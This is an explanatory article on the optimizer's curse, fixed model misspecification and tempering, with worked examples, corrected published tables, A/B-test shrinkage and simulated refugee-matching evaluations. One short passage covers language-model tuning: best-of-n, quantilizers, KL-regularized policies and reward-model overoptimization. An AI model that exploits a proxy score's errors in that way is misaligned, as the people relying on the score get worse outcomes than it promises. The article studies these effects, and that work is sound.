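# The optimizer's curse and fixed model misspecification: does the statistical case for tempering cover errors that optimization selects?

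## What are the two kinds of error being compared?

Most choices rest on estimates. For example, a company forecasts the profit of each project it could build and funds the one with the highest forecast. Two fairly separate bodies of work study the errors in such estimates. Statisticians who write about misspecification worry about errors that more data will not remove, because the model's form is wrong. Decision theorists who write about the optimizer's curse (the tendency of the best-looking option to turn out worse than it looked) worry about errors that make an option more likely to be chosen, which can include errors from misspecification.

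### Options, proxies and what the chooser gets

An option is anything a chooser could pick, such as a project, a medical treatment, a policy or an answer from a language model. Each option has a true value V, which the chooser doesn't see, so the chooser ranks options by an estimate or score U, called the proxy. The error is X = U − V, which is positive when the proxy overstates the option's value. For example, a project with a forecast profit of $12 million and a true value of $9 million has an error of $3 million.

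Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, take a project's "true value", V, to be the expected value that an analysis would find with unlimited time, money and computing power. In the same passage, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, they imagine a $50,000 consulting study used in place of a calculation that might cost millions. V is therefore an average. The actual profit will vary around it, and these differences average out over many decisions.

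Now let a chooser apply the same procedure again and again, and write π for the distribution of the options it ends up with. Averaging X = U − V over π gives

E_π[U] − E_π[V] = E_π[X].

The left side is the expected disappointment, which is the average forecast minus the average outcome. The right side is the selected error, which is the average error over the options chosen. If the estimates are noisy, this average is also taken over the noise. The identity assumes nothing about where the errors come from. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, derive the same identity for rules that assign treatments to people. In their version, a model's expected forecast for a rule equals the rule's true performance plus the model's average error on the assignments the rule makes.

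The subscript in the identity matters because the same X can average zero over ordinary options and have a large average over the chosen ones.

Disappointment also differs from regret, which is the value of the best available option minus the value of the chosen one. A chooser can be badly disappointed even after choosing the best option.

### How a model can stay wrong

A statistical model is a set of probability distributions, one for each value of a parameter. Fitting the model means using data to choose a parameter value or, for a Bayesian, to assign probabilities to the possible values. The model is misspecified if the distribution that generates the data is not in the set. No parameter value is then correct, though some are closer than others.

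The usual yardstick for "closer" is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions Q and P it is

D(Q‖P) = E_Q[ln(Q/P)],

the average, over outcomes drawn from Q, of the logarithm of how much more probable Q makes the outcome than P does. It is zero when the two agree and grows as Q moves away from P. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The parameter value whose distribution has the smallest divergence from the truth is the pseudo-true parameter. If Bayesian or other likelihood-based methods settle on any distribution in a misspecified model, they settle on this one, as Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) explain in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*.

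When a model predicts an outcome from inputs, such as profit from the size of a project, the divergence in this definition is an average over the inputs as they occur in the data. The pseudo-true parameter therefore depends on where the data came from as well as on the truth and the model.

Suppose a project of size t has true value 10t − t², which rises with size, peaks at size 5 and falls back to zero at size 10. Past projects had sizes 1, 2 and 3 in equal numbers, with true values 9, 16 and 21. The analyst fits a straight line with normal noise of constant variance. For that model, the KL-closest line is the least-squares line, U = 3⅓ + 6t. Its errors at the three sizes are +⅓, −⅔ and +⅓, which average zero. A million more records at the same sizes would leave the slope at 6. If the past projects had had sizes 6, 7 and 8, the same procedure would have given a slope of −4.

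So fitting controls the average of X under the distribution of the data, but it doesn't control X away from the data. At size 8, for example, the line fitted to small projects forecasts 51⅓, but the true value is 16. That error of 35⅓ does no harm as long as the company keeps to small projects.

### Shared bias, uneven bias and fresh noise

How selection affects an error depends on how the error varies between options and whether a new estimate would reproduce it. The table compares three simple cases. Every option has a true value of zero, so the scores contain only error. The chooser draws some options at random and keeps the one with the highest score. The middle columns give the expected disappointment.

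| Error | 1 option | Best of 3 | Best of 10 | A second estimate of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Shared bias: +1 on every option | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | errs by +1 again |
| (b) Uneven bias: +3 on one option in ten, −⅓ on the rest | 0.00 | 0.57 | 1.84 | repeats the winner's error |
| (c) Fresh noise: a new standard normal draw for each estimate | 0.00 | 0.85 | 1.54 | errs by zero on average |

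The figures for fresh noise are Smith and Winkler's. Those for uneven bias follow from the chance that n draws all miss the overrated tenth, which is 0.9ⁿ, so the expected error of the winner is 3 − (10/3)·0.9ⁿ. Over ordinary options, the uneven bias and the fresh noise both have mean zero and standard deviation one, so a check on typical options that used only the mean and standard deviation could not tell them apart.

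A bias shared by every option doesn't affect the choice, because adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. The disappointment it causes is also the same however many options are searched. Suppose a company is choosing between two projects worth 10 and 8. If its forecaster adds 3 to both, the company still picks the better project, so its disappointment is 3 and its regret is 0. If the forecaster adds 3 only to the weaker project, the scores are 10 and 11, and the company picks the wrong one. Its disappointment is still 3, but its regret is now 2.

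Uneven bias and fresh noise both grow with search, at least at first, but they differ in the last column. Someone who suspects fresh noise can estimate the winner again from new data, and the new estimate will be right on average. With uneven bias, the new estimate will have the same bias as the first. Bastani and colleagues make this point about sample splitting, the practice of choosing with a model fitted to one part of the data and evaluating the choice with a model fitted to another part. Splitting removes the optimism that comes from noise but not the optimism that comes from a biased model, because the models fitted to both parts share the same bias.

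(Noise, once someone has written the estimate down, is a number like any other. "Fresh" is a claim about what would happen on a second attempt.)

Real errors combine both kinds. Smith and Winkler mention rival plans for developing an oil field, which may all rest on a single estimate of the oil in place. To the extent that an error in that estimate shifts every plan's forecast by the same amount, it is a shared bias and does not change the ranking. Selection can act only on the errors specific to each plan.

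An error can therefore be both fixed and selected. It is fixed if evaluating the same option again gives the same error, while "selected" describes the distribution of options over which the error is averaged. The uneven bias in the table is fixed, and its average over selected options is 1.84 when there are ten to choose from.

### Measuring how hard a search is

The claim that disappointment grows with search requires a measure of search. The usual starting point is a base distribution, the distribution of options before anyone optimizes, such as a firm's past decisions or a language model's outputs before tuning. A search procedure turns the base into a different distribution, the π of the identity above, and D(π‖base) measures how far it has moved. This is the same divergence that compares the truth with a model in fitting, but here it compares what the chooser picks with what the chooser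 would have got without searching.

The simplest procedure is best-of-n: draw n options from the base and keep the one with the highest proxy score. If no two options tie, its divergence is easy to work out. Give each option a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the base distribution that scores no higher. For an ordinary draw u is uniform. For the best of n it has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the average log ratio is ln n + (n − 1)·E[ln u]. The average of ln u for the highest of n uniform draws is −1/n, and the result is

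ln n − (n − 1)/n.

That comes to 1.40 nats for n = 10, 3.62 for n = 100 and 5.91 for n = 1,000, so a hundredfold increase in n adds about 4.5 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound, though many papers on language models quote it as an equality for every case. Their counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Selection can at most pick the good output every time, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when each output is so improbable that the n draws are unlikely to contain repeats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to a wider class that includes continuous options.

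A quantilizer sets the limit differently, by sampling at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, as ranked by the proxy. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the main guarantee that its expected cost is at most 1/q times that of drawing from the base. Every option in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as probable as under the base distribution, so the divergence is ln(1/q). For q = 0.1 that is 2.30 nats, noticeably more than for best-of-10, which lands outside the top tenth about 35% of the time.

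Engineers who tune language models often use a softer method still, the KL-regularized policy, where "policy" means a rule for drawing options at random. They look for the distribution π that maximizes

E_π[U] − β·D(π‖base),

where β sets the price of moving away from the base. Beirami and colleagues give the solution: the new probability of an option is proportional to its base probability times e^(U/β). Every option keeps some probability, and high scorers gain exponentially. A small β means a hard search. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the same formula as an instance of Bayes' rule, with the base as the prior and the exponentiated score as the evidence.

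Divergence is a good scale for comparing amounts of optimization within one method, but a poor one for comparing different methods. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning, which adjusts a language model step by step towards higher scores, produces far more divergence than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimization. One reason is that a model can drift in ways unrelated to the score, which adds divergence without any selection. A small, well-targeted change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding very little divergence.

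### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, split it into four mechanisms. Causal Goodhart needs someone to intervene in the system, and adversarial Goodhart needs someone to work against the chooser. The other two need only selection, which Manheim and Garrabrant model as the chooser accepting every state whose proxy score reaches a threshold c.

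Regressional Goodhart is the shortfall that comes from selecting on a proxy that equals the goal plus error. Manheim and Garrabrant model the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the goal and X is normally distributed noise. An option with a very high U probably has a high V and a high X, so its value is predictably lower than its score. They regard this shortfall as unavoidable for any inexact proxy.

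Extremal Goodhart occurs when a proxy fails at extreme options because its relation to the goal there differs from the one seen in ordinary cases. This can happen in two ways. In model insufficiency, an approximation is good enough in the ordinary region where it was learned, but selection moves to a region where it is poor. For example, a low-degree polynomial may be fitted where the higher-order terms happen to be small. The straight line fitted to projects of sizes 1 to 3 fails at size 8 for the same reason. In a change of regime, the relation shifts at some boundary. For example, V = U + x for scores up to a, and V = U + y beyond it, where even perfect knowledge of x gives no information about y. An anemometer that reads low once the wind exceeds its design limit fails in this way. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference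 between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply.

The distinction between fixed and fresh errors does not match the one between extremal and regressional errors. If a fixed error is scattered over the options and unrelated to their value, someone who searches once and sees only the scores can't tell it from noise. It becomes an extremal problem when it is concentrated in a region that ordinary data seldom reach but that searching for high scores leads to.

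Statisticians address some of the trouble that misspecification causes by raising the likelihood in Bayes' rule to a power η, usually below 1, so that the data count for less against the prior. Grünwald and van Ommen are among those who argue for the resulting tempered posterior, and they judge it by how well it predicts new cases from the same source as the data. Disappointment depends on the average error over the distribution that search produces, which in extremal Goodhart may hardly overlap with the distribution of the data. Does the case for tempering also apply to that average?

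## Why does the best-looking option disappoint, and how does that grow with search?

A company that funds the project with the highest forecast should expect disappointment, even if its forecasts for every project are right on average. Smith and Winkler attribute this disappointment to selection, not to any fault in the estimates.

### The proof, and a corrected table

Number the options 1 to n, and let option i have true value V_i and estimate U_i. The estimates are unbiased if E[U_i | V] = V_i for every option, whatever the true values happen to be. Let c be the chosen option, the one with the highest estimate, and let b be the option that is truly best. Then

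U_c − V_c ≥ U_c − V_b ≥ U_b − V_b.

The left inequality holds because no option is worth more than b, and the right one because no option has a higher estimate than c. The true values alone determine which option is b, so U_b − V_b averages to zero over the noise, and the expected disappointment on the left cannot be negative. Ben-Haim gives the proof in this form. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds that the expected disappointment is zero only if the chooser is certain to pick the best option.

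The same chain connects disappointment with regret. Going from the left term to the middle one drops V_b − V_c, which is the regret, so

disappointment = regret + (U_c − V_b).

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, use this identity to separate the questions a manager might ask after an experiment. With unbiased estimates the bracket is never negative on average, so expected disappointment is at least as large as expected regret. (Biased estimates break that link. If a forecaster underrates the better of two projects, worth 10 and 8, by 3, the company picks the worse one and isn't disappointed at all.)

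The expected disappointment of 0.85 for the best-looking of three options assumes that all three have the same true value. Smith and Winkler call this the worst case, in a sense, because the options would be indistinguishable even with perfect estimates. They then spread the true values out to −Δ, 0 and Δ, keeping the noise's standard deviation at 1. The disappointment figures they published for this case in 2006 were wrong, and they replaced them in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007).

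| Spacing Δ | Disappointment, as first printed | Disappointment, corrected | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The correction attributes the error to the simulation model but gives no details. The old figures match the average of U_c − V_b to within about 0.01, so they seem to have left out the regret. At a spacing of 1, the regret averages 0.32, the difference between the corrected figure of 0.54 and the old one of 0.22. Disappointment therefore fades much more slowly as spacing grows than the 2006 paper suggested. At this spacing, a chooser who picks the best option almost three times in four still overestimates the result by more than half a standard deviation. Ben-Haim's 2019 notes reproduce the old figures, so anyone quoting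 the figures should check which version they have.

Expected disappointment also depends on how the errors in the estimates are correlated. Suppose two options have equal value, and each estimate is equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the expected disappointment is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. It falls to 0 if the errors always have the same sign, and rises to 1 if they always have opposite signs, because one estimate is then always too high and the chooser picks that option.

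### Oil leases, jars of coins and capital projects

Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, described a closely related effect in 1971. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, their company had won everything it bid on at one lease sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years, and it wanted to avoid doing so again. In an auction, many bidders estimate the value of one object, while Smith and Winkler's chooser estimates the values of many objects. The mathematics is much the same, since the firm with the most optimistic geologists tends to win the tract.

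Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, distinguishes two versions of the auction problem. The winner may pay more than a tract is worth and lose money, or may make a profit but find the tract worth less than the winner's experts estimated. "Disappointment" here refers to the second, milder version.

Thaler also reports an experiment by Max Bazerman and William Samuelson that separates average error from selected error. They auctioned jars of coins and other objects, each worth $8, to classes of business students. The students' average guess was $5.13, which was $2.87 too low. Yet the average winning bid was $10.01, so winners overpaid by an average of $2.01, because the auction selected the highest of many bids.

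The evidence from real oil leases is mixed. At the 1969 Alaska North Slope sale, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. This gap shows that estimates differed widely, but not that anyone overpaid. Walter Mead and colleagues later studied 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico and found an average present-value loss of $192,128 per lease at a 12.5% discount rate. Kenneth Hendricks and colleagues used a 5% real rate and other assumptions for the same sales, and concluded that the firms would have made money even without the later rise in oil prices. But they also calculated that 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by scaling all their bids down. The two studies disagree about whether the bidders lost money, but both give some support to the idea that they expected too much.

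Researchers soon extended the idea from auctions to ordinary decisions. Smith and Winkler cite a 1974 note by Keith Brown on the apparent bias of revenue estimates for capital investment projects. They take the term "postdecision surprise", meaning the realized value minus the estimate, from a 1984 paper by Richard Harrison and James March.

### A search over 10, 100 and 1,000 options

The examples so far had fixed true values. When true values vary, a wider search can also find better options. Let each option's true value V be an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, and let its estimate be U = V + X, where the noise X is another independent standard normal draw. Variances add, so U has variance 2 and standard deviation 1.41. The highest of n standard normal draws averages 1.54 for n = 10, 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. The highest of n estimates averages 1.41 times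 these values.

On average, half of any estimate U is value, V, and half is error, X. V and X have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so for any given U they have the same average. Since they add up to U, that average is U/2.

| Options searched | Top estimate | True value of the choice | Disappointment | Best true value available | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
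| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 0.95 |

Going from 10 options to 1,000 raises both the disappointment and the true value of the chosen option by 1.20. Each extra option is still worth having if examining it uses no resources, so greater disappointment alone doesn't mean that the search has gone too far.

The disappointment grows slowly with the number of options. The highest of n standard normal draws rises roughly as √(2 ln n) when n is large, and the top estimate and the disappointment rise in proportion to it. The formula is too high for modest n, giving 3.03 for n = 100 when the exact figure is 2.51. Going from 10 options to 100 adds 0.69 to the disappointment, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.52. For all three search sizes, the disappointment is between 0.92 and 0.94 times the square root of the KL divergence from the base distribution.

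The even split between value and error comes from the equal variances. If V has variance τ² and the noise has variance σ², value makes up a share

w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

of a high estimate, and error makes up the rest. With τ² = 1 and σ² = 3, the best-looking of 100 options has an average estimate of 5.02, but its true value averages only 1.25. Even then, true value keeps rising with search. It does so because the noise is normal; an error with heavier tails can crowd value out at the top of the ranking.

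### Shrinking the estimates

In the example with equal variances, halving every estimate corrects the bias. This shrinkage lowers the average top estimate among 100 options from 3.55 to 1.77, which is the average true value of the chosen option. Halving doesn't change the ranking, so the chooser picks the same option as before and the average regret stays at 0.73.

This is a special case of the remedy Smith and Winkler propose. The chooser specifies a prior distribution of true values among options of this kind and describes how noisy the estimates are. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior mean for each option, E[V_i | U], by which the chooser ranks the options. When the values and the noise are normal and the prior mean is m, the posterior mean is m + w(U_i − m), so each estimate moves part of the way back towards the prior mean.

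A posterior mean remains right on average after selection because it is conditional on the estimates, which the chooser knows and which determine the choice. An unbiased estimate lacks this protection because it is right on average only for a given set of true values, which the chooser doesn't know. Once the estimates are known, the chosen option is fixed, and its expected value is its posterior mean. This holds for every possible set of estimates, so the expected disappointment is zero under any rule that picks an option from the estimates alone, however extensive the search.

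*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* uses the same reasoning to show that ranking by posterior means also leads to choices that are, on average, at least as good as those from ranking by raw estimates. The two rankings differ when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1. Option A has an estimate of 3 with noise variance 3, and option B has an estimate of 2 with noise variance 1. The posterior means are 3/4 for A and 1 for B, so B is the better choice despite its lower estimate.

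A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on Smith and Winkler's paper, offered an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The label on each box shows the number of coins plus the difference between two dice rolls. One label shows 50, and the dice for that box have a single side, so it holds exactly 50 coins. The other nine boxes have 20-sided dice and labels from 36 to 60, but each holds 45 coins. Someone who picks the box with the highest label therefore gets five fewer coins than the box with one-sided dice holds.

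The labels themselves give reason to doubt the 60. The nine noisy labels average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5, of which the dice account for 66.5. That leaves about 5 for real differences between the boxes, so w is only about 0.07 and the label of 60 shrinks to 49.4. This puts the box labelled 50 slightly ahead. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes because it estimates the prior from the same results it then corrects.

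The guarantee of zero disappointment holds only if the prior is correct. In the example of 100 options with equal variances, a chooser who believes that true values have variance 4, when they have variance 1, keeps four fifths of each estimate instead of half. The chooser then forecasts 2.84 for the winner and gets 1.77. Most of the correction is lost, although every step after the choice of prior was correct.

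Companies that run online experiments have a lot of data for estimating a prior. In these experiments, or A/B tests, a company shows different versions of a product to randomly chosen users and usually launches the versions that score well. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) tested shrinkage on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated with new samples. Measured against the repeats, the uncorrected estimates had a mean absolute error of 1.280 thousandths. Shrinking them all by a common rule reduced the error to 1.121 thousandths. The repeats are noisy too, so no method could have reduced it to zero.

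The common rule shrank the winners too much, and a hybrid method that treats each experiment separately did better still, with an error of 1.012. It replaces the common prior variance τ² with (U² + τ²)/4, so a larger estimate gets a wider prior. With τ² = σ² = 1 and a prior mean of 0, the common rule reduces estimates of 3 and 10 to 1.5 and 5, while the hybrid rule reduces them to 2.14 and 9.62. The hybrid rule's correction approaches zero as estimates grow.

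That is sensible if a few product changes have very large effects, and Meta's data suggest that some do. It would be a mistake in the normal example above, where it would reduce a winning estimate of 4.58 among 1,000 options only to 3.88, although options with that estimate are worth 2.29 on average. Simulations by Mudd and colleagues support both points. When the normal prior was correct, no other rule was expected to beat the common one, but when true effects had very heavy tails, the common rule did worse than no correction. How far to shrink an extreme estimate therefore depends on beliefs about extreme options, and a prior may be hard to trust that far out.

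Whether shrinkage is enough also depends on which tests are being selected from. Mudd and colleagues show that if a company tests many different changes and launches those that pass a threshold, the posterior needs no further adjustment for selection. If the company instead tests one change many times and keeps only the runs that passed, the true effect is the same in every run, so the runs it keeps passed by luck. The analyst then has to model the selection explicitly.

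### Fresh samples and intervals for winners

Someone who doesn't trust any prior can estimate the winner's value again from new data, since the noise in the new estimate played no part in the choice. The same idea works inside learning algorithms. Q-learning, a method that learns the value of actions by trial and error, repeatedly uses the highest of its own noisy estimates, so those estimates drift upwards. Hado van Hasselt's Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, chooses an action with one and takes that action's value from the other.

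When new data aren't available, an experimenter can split the existing data, using one half to choose a treatment and the other to estimate its effect. This avoids the selection bias, but choosing with less data makes the choice worse. A formula from Berman and colleagues for two treatments implies a noticeable loss in small experiments. Suppose the true means differ by 0.2 standard deviations of the individual outcomes, with 50 people on each treatment. An experimenter who chooses with all the data picks the worse treatment 16% of the time. Choosing with half the data raises that to 24% and increases expected regret by about half. Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost precision by swapping the roles of the two halves and averaging the results.

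Berman and colleagues compared these and other corrections in simulations, including one calibrated to experiments on the testing platform Optimizely. Based on the calibrated simulation, they recommend cross-fitting for the least biased forecast of the chosen treatment, Bayesian shrinkage for the smallest squared error, and the uncorrected comparison for the lowest regret. A company may therefore need no correction to decide which version to launch, but it does need one to budget for the result.

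Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019), in *Inference on Winners*, use all the data both to choose the winner and to estimate its value, and correct the confidence interval for the selection. Without a correction, the usual 95% interval around a winner can contain the true value far less than 95% of the time. Suppose n options are equally good and have independent normal estimates. The winner's interval misses the true value whenever the highest estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors too high, so it covers the true value with a probability of about 0.975ⁿ, which is 95% for two options, 78% for ten and 28% for fifty.

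Andrews and colleagues correct the winner's estimate using the runner-up's. If the runner-up's estimate was 2.0, the winner's must have been above 2.0, so its distribution, given that it won, is a normal curve with everything below 2.0 cut off. Their corrected estimate is the true value that would put the observed estimate at the median of this truncated curve. Using other quantiles in place of the median gives the ends of a confidence interval.

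For a winning estimate of 2.5 with a standard error of 1, the corrected value is 2.49 if the runner-up scored 0, so a clear winner keeps almost its whole estimate. The corrected value falls to about 1.43 if the runner-up scored 2.0, and to about −4.3 if it scored 2.4, which hardly anyone would accept as a forecast. Because near-ties make the conditional method very unstable, Andrews and colleagues also offer a hybrid, which limits the answer using a wider interval that covers the true values of all the options at once.

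The correction can matter in practice. In an experiment on matching offers for charitable donations, the corrected estimates for the best-performing offer fell below the usual confidence interval. Andrews and colleagues also simulated the selection of neighbourhoods that seem to offer children good economic prospects, calibrating the simulations to data from the 50 largest US commuting zones. Picking the top neighbourhoods severely biased their estimates in many zones. Empirical Bayes reduced the bias but did not remove it, because the usual normal prior corrects the bias only when that prior matches the distribution of true effects.

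Their method needs no prior, but like the other remedies in their standard form, it assumes that the estimates are unbiased before selection. Uneven bias violates that assumption. A fresh sample repeats b_i, the bias on option i, so the corrected interval is an interval for V_i + b_i, not V_i. Empirical Bayes subtracts the noise variance from the variance of the estimates and treats the remainder, including any variation in b_i, as real differences in value. The replications at Meta retested the same treatments on new samples, so they could expose lucky draws but not an error that both runs shared.

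## Can search exploit an error that is fixed?

Uneven bias is a fixed error that search can select. Bastani and colleagues show how an ordinary fitted model can produce it. Their main example has unlimited data and no noise, so none of the errors in it are due to chance.

### A close fit with its maximum in the wrong place

Suppose a company can set a treatment, such as a discount, at any strength t from 0 to 1. The outcome V rises linearly from 0 at t = 0 to a peak of 1 at t = t₀, then falls linearly to 0 at t = 1. Past treatments cover the range evenly, as they would in a randomized experiment. The analyst fits a line through the origin, U = st.

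Least squares sets the slope s to E[tV]/E[t²], where both averages run over the past treatments. The denominator is 1/3. In the numerator, the rising part of the curve contributes t₀²/3 and the falling part contributes (1 − t₀)(1 + 2t₀)/6, which add up to (1 + t₀)/6. So the slope is

s = (1 + t₀)/2,

and the mean squared error is

E[V²] − s²/3 = 1/3 − (1 + t₀)²/12.

With the peak at t₀ = 0.99, the slope is 0.995 and the mean squared error is 0.0033. The line accounts for 96% of the variance in outcomes. A chooser who maximizes the forecast picks t = 1, expects 0.995 and gets 0. The disappointment is 0.995, and the regret is 1 because t = 0.99 would have given 1.

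The line is slightly too low almost everywhere. Its error X is −0.015t up to the peak, turns positive just beyond it and climbs to 0.995 at t = 1. Over the past treatments X averages −0.0025, so a company that carried on as before would get results very slightly better than forecast. The line overestimates only in the last hundredth of the range, but because it rises, its maximum is there too.

The line fitted to projects of sizes 1 to 3 was wrong at size 8, far outside its data. Here the chooser stays within the range of the data, and 1% of the records come from beyond the peak. Those records are too few to change the fit much, and a straight line couldn't rise to the peak and then fall anyway. Moving the peak closer to the end of the range improves the fit but increases the disappointment. At t₀ = 0.9 the mean squared error is 0.0325 and the disappointment is 0.95, while at t₀ = 0.999 they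 are 0.0003 and 0.9995.

Bastani and colleagues accept that outcomes rarely collapse over such a small change in treatment. They needed a sharp drop because their example has only one dimension. When a company matches many treatments to people with many attributes, most combinations are rare in the data, and a simple model will overrate some of them even if its average error is zero. The optimizer can then select these overrated combinations person by person.

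### Why the usual checks miss the error

Bastani and colleagues surveyed the journal *Management Science* to find out how analysts defend forecasts of this kind. They found 55 papers from 2015 to 2024 that estimated a model from past data, used it to improve some decision and reported the improvement. Of these, 53 used a fitted model to estimate the improvement, and 35 of those used the same model that had picked the decisions. In defense of their forecasts, 25 papers cited the model's accuracy, 19 its stability when refitted to parts of the data, and 7 its calibration, meaning that outcomes match forecasts on average among cases with similar forecasts. Only four fitted a second model to separate data for the evaluation.

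The straight line would get past nearly all of these defences. It is accurate, and its data come from a randomized experiment. It is also stable, because any large sample of past treatments gives a slope of 0.995. A second model fitted to fresh data therefore also forecasts 0.995 at t = 1, and so appears to confirm the first model's mistaken forecast.

A calibration check could reveal the error, depending on how finely the cases are grouped. Suppose an analyst sorts the past cases by forecast into ten equal groups. In the top group the average forecast is 0.945 and the average outcome is 0.909, and in the other nine the forecasts are about 1.5% too low. Few analysts would worry about that. With a hundred groups, however, the top group would have an average forecast of 0.99 and an average outcome of 0.5, which would be hard to overlook. Still, for any fixed number of groups, the peak could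 lie close enough to 1 to hide the error. Bastani and colleagues argue that an accurate model is automatically well calibrated, but this holds only for calibration averaged over the data.

Accuracy, stability and calibration are all averages over the data, but the optimizer in this example picks a single point.

A model of the right form can have the same problem if its fitting method pulls coefficients towards zero, as ridge regression does. In a second example from Bastani and colleagues, a refugee with a personal score x has an outcome of bx (b > 0) in either of two cities, but almost all past refugees went to city B. The data can't show whether x matters in both cities or only in B, and ridge regression divides the effect about equally between the two explanations. It forecasts bx for B, which is correct, and about bx/2 for A. Refugees with negative scores therefore seem better off in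 A, and the forecast gain averages about 0.20b per refugee although the true gain is zero. Unlike the straight line, this model would become accurate with enough data if a constant share of refugees went to A. The proof lets that share shrink as the data grow, so that the prediction error vanishes while the false gain remains.

A poor fit doesn't always lead to a poor choice, either. Suppose the outcome were t², with the same spread of past treatments and the same kind of line. The slope would be 0.75 and the mean squared error 0.0125, nearly four times that of the line in the cliff example. Yet the chooser would pick t = 1, which is the best treatment, and get 1 after expecting 0.75. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) makes the more general point that the harm from a misspecified model depends on the direction of its error, and that a model can be clearly wrong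 in a direction that hardly affects the decision. An analyst therefore can't tell from the size of the misfit alone whether search will exploit it.

### Refugee matching with nothing to gain

When refugees without family ties arrive in the United States, a resettlement agency decides where they will live. In 2018 Kirk Bansak and colleagues proposed training models on past arrivals to predict who would find work where, then placing new arrivals to maximize predicted employment. Narges Ahani and colleagues developed a similar system in 2021. The two papers reported gains ranging from 22% to 75%, and both used the same models to choose the placements and to forecast their results.

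Bastani and colleagues built a simulated version of the American programme in which placement makes no difference to total employment. Each refugee's chance of finding work is the average of a personal score and a location score. Suppose two refugees have scores of 0.4 and 0.8, and two cities with one place each have scores of 0.2 and 0.6. One placement gives chances of 0.3 and 0.7, and the other gives 0.5 and 0.5, so the expected number employed is 1 either way.

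Each model was trained on 33,000 simulated refugees, then used to place 1,000 new ones among 43 locations. The placement was run 250 times, with new arrivals each time. The true gain was always zero, but the 2018 paper's method reported gains of around 60%.

The simulation compared three classes of model:

- **LASSO logistic regression**, which uses a penalty to set many coefficients to zero. It was stable but had the wrong form for the simulated outcomes. Its false gains were moderate.
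- **Honest random forests**, which average many decision trees and use separate data to shape the trees and to fill in their predictions. Their false gains were also moderate.
- **Gradient-boosted trees**, the choice of the 2018 paper, which add up many small trees. They produced by far the largest false gains, probably because they were unstable.

The researchers then retrained each model on resampled copies of the training data and used the new models to evaluate the original placements. The false gains were at least as large as before for the LASSO, smaller but still large for the boosted trees, and mostly gone for the honest forests.

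Bastani and colleagues warn against ranking the three classes on these results, because other settings of the simulation gave the LASSO and the forests larger biases than the boosted trees. The simulation shows that the evaluation method can produce a large estimated gain when there is none, but they say it doesn't show that the published placement policies are ineffective.

The 60% figure also doesn't isolate fixed misfit. If the boosted trees did worst because they were unstable, much of their false gain came from noise in the training data. The LASSO result looks more like fixed error, since retraining reproduced it. But resampled copies share much of the noise in the original data, so they can't fully separate fixed error from noise. Training a new model on another 33,000 simulated refugees would have separated them, because only the fixed error would have recurred.

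An evaluation can avoid the model by using real outcomes. Inverse probability weighting (IPW) uses only the refugees whom the agency happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them, and weights each one by the inverse of the probability of that placement. If the historical placements were random with known probabilities, this estimates the true average of V over the algorithm's choices without using U. But few refugees match. With 43 equally large locations, only about 23 of 1,000 would. An augmented version (AIPW) starts from the model's forecast and uses the matched refugees to correct it. A bad model makes AIPW less precise but doesn't bias it.

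The 2018 team has since applied these methods to real placements in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026). The paper explains that historical assignment was close to random, so the weights are fairly well known. In the original data, 33.7% of refugees had found work. The model forecast a gain of 13.2 percentage points. IPW estimated 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 28.8, and AIPW estimated 9.6 points, with an interval from −4.5 to 23.6. A newer data set with different models allowed a more precise comparison. In one analysis, the model forecast a gain of 8.4 points and AIPW estimated 8.6, with an interval from 3.1 to 14.0.

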